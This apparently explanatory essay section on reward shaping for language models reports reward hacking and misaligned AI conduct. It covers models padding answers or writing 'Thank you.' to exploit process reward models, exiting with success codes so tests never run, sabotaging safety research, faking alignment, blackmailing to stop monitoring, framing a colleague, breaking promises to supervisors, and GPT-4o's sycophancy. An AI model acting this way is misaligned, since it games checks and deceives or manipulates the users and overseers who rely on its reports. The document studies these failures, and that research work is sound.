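Gao and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The model received a reward of 5 for a right answer, plus a score between 0 and 1 for each step. It learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. One solution, to a question about the tenth term of a number sequence, opens with "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97 although they contain no mathematics. Later steps are single words and an emoji, but even those scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total reward reached 146.42,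 of which at most 5 could have come from a right answer.

The researchers also took correct solutions and repeated a step or added nonsense at the end, and the total reward rose. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step, or adjusting the reward for length, could still favour some kinds of repetition. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists meaningless repetition among the common failures of such training, along with right answers reached by wrong logic.

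The next table gives the model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. "Greedy" means the model always writes its most likely next token, and "sampled" means it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Reward in training | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Right answers only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Plus raw step scores | 11.16% | 14.68% |
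| Plus capped step scores | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Plus differences between step scores | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Plus capped differences | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The figures for raw step scores come from the first of five passes through the training data, because the model got much worse after that. The model received no rewards during the test, so the damage persisted after the rewards stopped, at least in a model that was no longer learning. But the test questions were the same kind as the training questions, so, as with the bicycle, the result doesn't show whether the model had learned a goal or a habit.

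### Two remedies and a worked example

The first remedy, capping, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. Good steps then get zero reward and poor steps get a negative one, so padding cannot raise the total.

The second remedy gives each step except the last two a reward equal to its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step gets its full score, and the last step gets only the reward for a right answer.

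Suppose an answer has three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The table compares raw scores, the differences Gao and colleagues use, and true potential-based shaping, where the potential is the score after each step and zero for both the bare question and the finished answer. The table assumes no discounting and leaves out the reward for a right answer.

| | Raw scores | Differences | Potential-based |
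|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Step 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Step 3, the final answer | 0.9 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Total | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Total with ten trivial steps, each scoring 0.9, before the final answer | 11.6 | 0.9 | 0 |

With raw scores, a padded wrong answer earns 11.6 and a short right one earns 7.6. With differences, padding adds nothing to the total.

However, the differences are not potential-based in the sense of the 1999 theorem. They add up to the score of the first step, which the model chooses, rather than the potential of the question, which it cannot change.

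At every later step before the last, the remaining differences also add up to that step's own score. So at the second step of the example, a trivial sentence that scores 0.9 still looks 0.1 better than the real step, which scores 0.8. This is the 2003 method for advice about actions, with the negative of the score as the potential, but it omits the correction that method needs when the agent chooses an action.

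The remaining bias is small. A right answer is worth 5, so an advantage of 0.1 is worth as much as a chance of success two percentage points higher, and the largest possible gap between scores is worth only 20 points. This is consistent with the results. Differences prevented the collapse but raised greedy accuracy by only 0.1 points over rewarding right answers alone. Gao and colleagues then used capped differences on five stronger models, with up to 7 billion parameters. The extra reward nearly always helped, though the strongest models' gains were mostly small under greedy decoding.

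### Why the ending matters more in text

A language model's text only grows, so unlike the agent in the corridor, the model cannot return to an earlier state. Any step reward can therefore be written as a difference in potential. Without discounting, the potential of each partial answer is the total step reward collected so far.

Even the raw scores that led to padding have the form Φ(s′) − Φ(s), but they fail the theorem's other condition, that the potential is zero at the end. In the padded answer, the final potential is 11.6. Showing that a step reward has this form therefore does not rule out padding, and a developer also needs to check the final potential.

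### Crediting the worst step

Cheng and colleagues blame the padding and similar failures on adding up the scores. In one of their training examples, the model wrote three planning steps and then six solution steps that contained mistakes. With summed scores, the update made the planning steps more likely and the mistaken solution steps less likely, so a model trained this way can learn to plan without solving anything.

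Their alternative scores an answer by its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that step's score as its return, and later steps get zero. Adding steps cannot raise the minimum score, so the model gains nothing by padding its answer.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 39.5% on five maths benchmarks before training. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and the average had fallen to around 30% by step 80. Crediting the worst step raised the average to 49.3% without any checked answers, compared with 48.3% for training on checked answers alone. It also reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many training steps. These scores are from the best version saved during training, which matters because the model eventually learned to exploit the process reward model in every run that relied on it alone.

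In the 7-billion-parameter run, the model began at step 270 to answer maths questions with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it gives a harmless sentence a high score even when no solution follows. An answer made up of only that sentence has no low-scoring step. Supplying correct answers for 800 of the 8,000 training problems prevented these responses and raised the average score to 53.3%.

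A potential that is zero for the question and at the end would have given both "Thank you." and a correct proof a total reward of zero. Potential-based shaping can help a model learn from a task reward but cannot replace one, so it was not an option for training without checked answers.

Checking answers is not a complete safeguard either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in another run, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that the checker still marked as right, and training collapsed within five updates.

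### One score for the whole answer

Many developers now give each answer a single score. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the answer gets that advantage.

If the developer adds up the shaping rewards to get that single score, the shaping collapses. Without discounting, an answer that starts from the question x₀ and ends as the text x_T receives

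Φ(x_T) − Φ(x₀)

All the answers in the group start from the same question, so subtracting the average removes Φ(x₀) and leaves only the final potential. If the final potential is zero for every answer, the shaping has no effect on any update, even with a small sample. If it varies, it is a bonus for some finished answers over others. The scores of the steps in between make no difference in either case.

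In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a bonus of this kind but prove that it preserves the set of optimal policies. They trained a model on about 103,000 pairs of correct solutions to score how well organised and efficient the reasoning is. A wrong answer earns 0, and a right one earns 0.8 plus 0.2 times its reasoning score, which lies between 0 and 1. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists an earlier method for writing code, Posterior-GRPO, whose reasoning reward also depends on the outcome, in that case the result of running the code.

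The proof defines the potential of a partial answer as its reasoning score if the finished answer is right, and zero otherwise. The shaping terms then cancel, leaving only the finished answer's potential as the bonus, but the 1999 theorem requires that potential to be zero. The potential is also not a function of the state, because a half-written answer does not determine whether the finished one will be right. The other two conditions cause less trouble, since the scoring model stays fixed during training and the reward used in practice has no discounting.

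If a model could always find the right answer, its optimal policies would still always be right, because right answers earn at least 0.8 and wrong ones earn nothing. But among the policies that are always right, only those with the highest reasoning scores would remain optimal.

A real model may have to trade correctness against style. Suppose one approach is right 95% of the time with a reasoning score of 0.1, and another is right 85% of the time with a score of 0.9. Their expected rewards are

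0.95 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.78

0.85 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.83

The bonus therefore favours the approach that is wrong more often.

GRPO can also magnify the bonus. If a group consists of two right answers with rewards of 0.90 and 0.98, dividing by the standard deviation gives them the same advantages that a wrong answer and a right one would get. Once a model answers a question correctly every time, the reasoning score alone determines the direction of the updates, however small its weight.

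The bonus seems to have helped. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 31.8% on science and general reasoning benchmarks with the bonus and 27.9% without it. On maths, it averaged 24.2% with the bonus and 20.4% without it. Another language model, used as a judge, also preferred the reasoning of the models trained with the bonus. These gains are evidence that the theorem doesn't accurately describe the method, because shaping that met the theorem's conditions would have changed nothing under GRPO. The bonus taught the models to prefer one kind of correct reasoning over another, as Zhang, Li and colleagues wanted.

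### A length potential that meets the conditions

In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict how much of an answer is left. Its output is −(1 − γˡ), where l is the number of tokens left. With γ = 0.997, one of the values they used, the output is about −0.95 when 1,000 tokens are left and −0.26 when 100 are left, and it rises to zero at the end.

They suggest using this prediction as a potential, and their version satisfies all three conditions. The potential is zero when the answer ends, the network stays frozen during training, and the shaping and the task use the same discount factor. The 2012 extension of the theorem does not require freezing the network, but freezing keeps the rewards stable for the critic.

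Suppose the network expects 1,000 more tokens, and the model then writes something that cuts this to 500. The shaping reward for that token is

0.997 × (−0.777) + 0.950 ≈ 0.175

If the prediction is accurate from then on, each ordinary token earns 0.003. If the answer had stayed long, the model would have earned 0.003 on each of 1,000 tokens. After discounting, the rewards total 0.950 either way, so the shaping highlights the choice that shortened the answer without making the shorter answer worth more.

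However, the shared discount factor already makes the task reward strongly favour short answers. At γ = 0.997, a right answer is worth about 0.22 after 500 tokens and 0.05 after 1,000. A developer might avoid this by leaving the task reward undiscounted and using 0.997 only in the shaping, but then the small shaping rewards for ordinary tokens would no longer shrink with time. If the predictions were accurate after the first token, a 2,000-token answer would receive about 3 more than a 1,000-token one, which is three times the reward for being right, so a potential meant to encourage progress towards the end would teach the model to write needlessly long answers.

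Zhang, Yang and colleagues used the network only to predict and control the length of answers as a model wrote them. They did no reinforcement learning with this potential, so there is no evidence yet of how the shaping would affect a trained model.

### Language models that write the rewards

A language model can also write the shaping rewards for another agent. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write code that measures a simulated robot arm's progress on a task, and used that measure as the potential. The code stays fixed during training, and the shaping uses the agent's own discount factor. But their theorem does not require the potential to be zero at the end of an episode, and their published example does not set it to zero.

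In that example, the arm has to pick up an object and carry it to a target. Progress rises to almost 3 as the object nears the target, then falls to 1 when the task is complete. If the episode ends there, the leftover potential acts as a small extra reward for finishing, which probably does no harm. If time runs out just short of the target, the leftover potential has almost no effect, because a potential of 3 after 500 steps is worth about 0.02 at γ = 0.99. The sudden fall of about 2 is more of a problem, because it can discourage an agent early in training from taking the last step, as in the corridor. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* prevents this by keeping the potential below 0.9 when the goal is worth 1, so that the last step always earns a positive net reward.

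A worse mistake in the code is that it measures progress towards the target by dividing the distance left by the distance the object has already moved. When the object has moved one centimetre and has 30 to go, progress drops to −27. Using this measure as a potential mostly makes learning harder, because the agent gets back what it lost as the object moves on. It would penalise the arm for picking the object up if it were used as a direct reward.

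Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested giving the agent its progress directly as a reward. Its total reward kept rising during training, but its success rate rose and then fell. With the potential-based version, learning stayed stable and the agents succeeded far more often. The missing condition therefore seems to have mattered less here than whether agents were rewarded for progress itself or for changes in it.

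In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), Wang, Tang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for PPO agents in small grid worlds. They state that these rewards need not be potential-based and may change which behaviour is best. In a game where the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, one generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.

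Because they had no theorem, Wang and colleagues looked for such failures directly. After a short trial run, their system flags any reward function under which the agent earns a high average reward but succeeds less than 20% of the time, and has the language model revise it. In the key-and-door game, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping, 58.3% with the first reward function the model wrote, and 97.6% after revision. Part of the improvement came from including a list of common mistakes in the request. When the model also had full instructions and that list for its first attempt, revising no longer gave a statistically clear advantage.

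The check can also raise false alarms. In three runs of another game, agents did better when the researchers switched off the warning about high reward and low success, perhaps because it had prompted changes to rewards that were already working. But a check of this kind needs no theorem, and it would have caught the padded maths answers, whose reward rose while their accuracy fell.

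## Language models that kept a rewarded habit

Unlike the models that learned to pad their maths answers in a research experiment, ChatGPT picked up a rewarded habit in ordinary commercial training. Its developers took months to find the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

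The cause was an auxiliary style reward, used during reinforcement learning, for answers that suited ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. Choosing this personality added a system prompt (instructions that the model reads before the conversation) asking for playful language and enthusiasm for science. When mentions of goblins jumped again with GPT-5.4, OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher, which nobody had intended.

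Responses with the Nerdy prompt made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. The prompt alone would explain some of the gap, since it includes an instruction to be playful. But a third of the mentions appeared in responses without the Nerdy prompt, where the Nerdy reward had never applied.

### How the words spread

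OpenAI tracked how often creature words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, which is the best evidence that the habit spread within reinforcement learning.

The same relative increase can mean very different absolute increases. If the word became ten times as common everywhere, it might go from 1% to 10% of Nerdy answers but only from 0.01% to 0.1% of the others. A simple mechanism would produce this pattern. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities, and adding the same amount to a rare word's score multiplies its probability by about the same factor in any context. If this happened, the model became more likely to write "goblin" in general, instead of learning to write it when asked to be nerdy. OpenAI's word counts fit this explanation but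 don't prove it.

The words could also spread through training data, because developers reuse models' answers in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example text. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A reward that makes a word more common can therefore influence a later model that never receives the reward. Small amounts of data may be enough. In *Countdown-Code*, an experiment on models that cheat at number puzzles, models learned to cheat when only 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained cheating, and the cheating resurfaced in later reinforcement learning. However, cheating earned reward in that experiment, whereas mentioning goblins outside the Nerdy condition earned nothing from the Nerdy reward.

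Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated the habit by fine-tuning small open-weight models on answers that all mention a goblin. They trained each model under one system prompt and tested it under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers with that prompt and 50.5% with other prompts. When the training prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit appeared mostly under that prompt, at a rate 61.9 percentage points higher than under other prompts.

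The order of training mattered too. Across three training prompts, the models mentioned goblins in only 0.4% of answers under other prompts. The rate was 68.0% for models that had first learned the habit with no system prompt, although that first stage alone had already raised it to 46.4%.

These results make it plausible that reused data amplified the habit, because goblin-filled examples under ordinary prompts spread it much further than examples under a distinctive persona. The results may still be consistent with OpenAI's finding about reinforcement learning, since even a rise to 0.4% can be a large relative increase for such a rare word.

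GPT-5.5 used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. This does not establish that the habit outlasted its reward, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, and the Nerdy reward may still have been active. The fine-tuning data also still contained the words. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the data, but its account does not separate the effects of the reward and the data on GPT-5.5. That would require comparing copies of the model trained with only one of them.

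### A habit or a goal

Even if a habit clearly outlasted its reward, it might not be a goal. The agent in the keys-and-chests game navigated unfamiliar mazes to reach useless keys and gave up discounted reward to do so, but putting a goblin in a metaphor takes no planning and requires the model to give up almost nothing. The goblin habit fits Turner's corrected account, in which reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, so there is no need to assume that the model is trying to bring up goblins.

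Researchers could test whether the model is trying to mention goblins by setting a task where a stray creature makes the answer wrong, or by letting the model choose between a subject that offers an excuse for goblins and one that doesn't. OpenAI reports no such test, but its temporary fix for Codex, its coding tool, came close to one. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which starts "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for creatures that are clearly relevant. A model that was trying to mention goblins might have looked for ways to make them relevant. OpenAI does not report how GPT-5.5 responded to the instruction.

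Another approach is the test described earlier, which trains a model on invented documents about what its grader prefers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran it on two copies of each model. They taught one copy that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and that another authority prefers ordinary loops. They taught the second copy the reverse. A model that wrote list comprehensions only out of habit would write them equally often in both cases, so the difference between the copies measures how far the model follows the grader.

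The average difference was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version of it that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its graders. The difference also tended to grow over a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish the task only by breaking the promise. What o3 believed the grader rewarded had a much larger effect on whether it kept the promise late in training than early in training.

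This is better evidence of a goal than any count of goblins, because the models changed their behaviour to suit the grader's supposed preference, even against the wishes of users or developers. But the goal is the grader's approval, not the particular thing that training rewarded. Højmark and colleagues also point out that a model can exploit a grader through a narrow rule, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about reward.

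### A thumbs-up signal and a flattering model

An auxiliary bonus can also change a model's behaviour by outweighing the rewards that restrained it. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o the next day.

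The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model handled memory and recent data. OpenAI thought each change might have contributed to the sycophancy. In an early assessment, it said it believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small example shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. With the primary reward alone, frankness wins easily. If the ratings make up 40% of the total, the frank answer scores

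0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64

and the flattering one scores

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66

With this mixture, the best policy is now to flatter. A model trained on it would be doing what earns the most reward, as the bicycle agent was if circling was its best policy.

OpenAI's pre-release checks did not catch the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy.

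Sycophancy looks more like a goal than the goblins do, because flattering one person and stoking another's anger are different ways to please them. But a general tendency to agree with whatever the user has just said would produce both behaviours. The episode also doesn't show how long the sycophancy would have lasted without the ratings, because OpenAI went back to an older model instead of training the new one further.

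### The same reward with different instructions

In the cases so far, developers changed the reward and the model's behaviour changed with it. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues published an Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, that kept the reward the same and changed how the training prompt described the rewarded behaviour. Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task as intended.

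The researchers told a model about several hacks, either in its prompt or through invented documents, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments where those hacks worked. One hack was to end the program with a success code before any tests ran. Once the model had learned to hack, it also misbehaved in unrelated situations by sabotaging safety research, cooperating with malicious actors and pretending to be aligned. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misbehavior emergent misalignment.

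When the system prompt in training presented hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack but did not develop the broader misalignment. Other researchers call this method inoculation prompting. The grader rewarded the same hacks with and without this prompt, so the reward function cannot explain the difference.

*Inoculation Prompting* illustrates the idea with a model fine-tuned on answers that are all in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompt includes "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model uses capitals but still answers in English when that instruction is absent. The instruction already makes Spanish likely, so training puts little pressure on the model to change its usual language. Similarly, if the prompt allows hacking, training may put less pressure on the model to become one that hacks without permission.

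Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated the main result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a model could pass only by cheating, and ran training five times per condition. By the end, the models that had learned to hack did so almost every time. The researchers averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model used blackmail to stop a monitoring system and whether it framed a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models trained without permission to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models whose prompts described hacking as aligned behaviour scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

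The researchers also tried to change the model's view of hacking before reinforcement learning began, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model came to endorse this view, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any of the runs without the documents (p = 0.008). A model's stated view of a rewarded behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how that behaviour will generalize.

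A replication at the UK AI Security Institute had less clear results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open-weight models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models that were told about the hacks learned to use them under most settings, but became broadly misaligned only sometimes. In the most misaligned of these runs, average misalignment was between 4.0% and 6.4%. The researchers also trained Olmo-7B once under each of six prompts. The highest rates of blackmail and framing came from runs with inoculation prompts, the opposite of what Anthropic's result would predict, but one run per prompt is too few to be conclusive.

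Zhao and colleagues measured whether models went on hacking, not whether they became misaligned in other ways. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where the model could write its own test function and pass automatically. The table gives the share of answers that hacked the tests afterwards:

| System prompt in the test | Ordinary training | Training prompt that permitted hacking | Penalty for drifting from the original model |
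|---|---|---|---|
| Expert programmer | 49.8% | 42.7% | 0.2% |
| None | 41.8% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Helpful assistant | 54.7% | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| Do not reward hack | 53.6% | 39.1% | 0.0% |

After ordinary training, the model hacked about as often when the prompt forbade it as when it didn't. This could still be a habit rather than a value, since the model had only one way to hack and could use it on every problem. Permitting the hack during training reduced hacking only partly, and the results varied widely between runs.

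The last column comes from a method that kept the grader's reward unchanged but penalized the model if its answers without a system prompt drifted from the original model's. Hacking almost disappeared, while accuracy under the programmer prompt was 44.2%, close to the 45.4% from ordinary training. Because the penalty changes what training optimizes, this is not a clean example of one reward producing two outcomes. But Zhao and colleagues suspect the penalty works mainly by making the model less likely to try the hack, which gives training fewer chances to reinforce it. Shaping rewards also work by changing what an agent tries early in training.

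### Is the difference only in the test?

A model trained with a special prompt and tested without it faces a bigger change between training and testing than one given ordinary prompts in both. It may therefore seem better behaved only because the test doesn't resemble its training. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, examined seven experimental setups and found that this mismatch can lead researchers to misread the results.

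In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that standard tests can miss misaligned behavior. When they mixed examples of insecure code into harmless training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. For a model trained on 20% insecure code, the rate rose to 22.3% when they asked for answers formatted as Python strings, which resembled the code examples. Models fine-tuned with inoculation prompts also seemed aligned on standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the one from training, even if it had the opposite meaning. The effect was smaller but still present when the models learned from their own answers, as they do in reinforcement learning.

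However, the change of prompt between training and testing does not seem to explain the whole benefit of inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compared inoculation prompts with placebo prompts in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Strong inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, outperforming the placebos, and some of the protection remained when the test included the same prompt. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that the method rarely taught models to correct a user's wrong answer.

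The size of the effect is therefore uncertain and probably depends on the model and the kind of training. But the experiments give good reason to think that two models can learn the same rewarded behaviour from the same reward and still act differently elsewhere. So a theorem about reward functions cannot by itself guarantee that shaping leaves a model's goals unchanged, because something outside the reward function also affects what the model learns.

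### What a potential would have done

None of the rewards in these cases was potential-based. The Nerdy reward and the user ratings were direct bonuses, and in the hacking experiments the task reward itself was flawed. The cases are evidence that a model can internalize the effects of a reward, but not that it would internalize a potential.

Suppose OpenAI had used the Nerdy score of the text so far as a potential, and set it to zero at the end of each answer. If writing "goblin" raised the score from 0.5 to 0.7 and nothing later changed it, the model would gain 0.2 for the word and lose that 0.2 when the answer ended. As with step rewards, the word would have no net effect on a single score for the whole answer, though an algorithm with a partly trained critic might reinforce it for a while.

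But a potential-based reward would not have taught the model to prefer a nerdy style either. OpenAI added the bonus to change which answers counted as best under the Nerdy prompt, and potential-based shaping is designed to prevent such changes.
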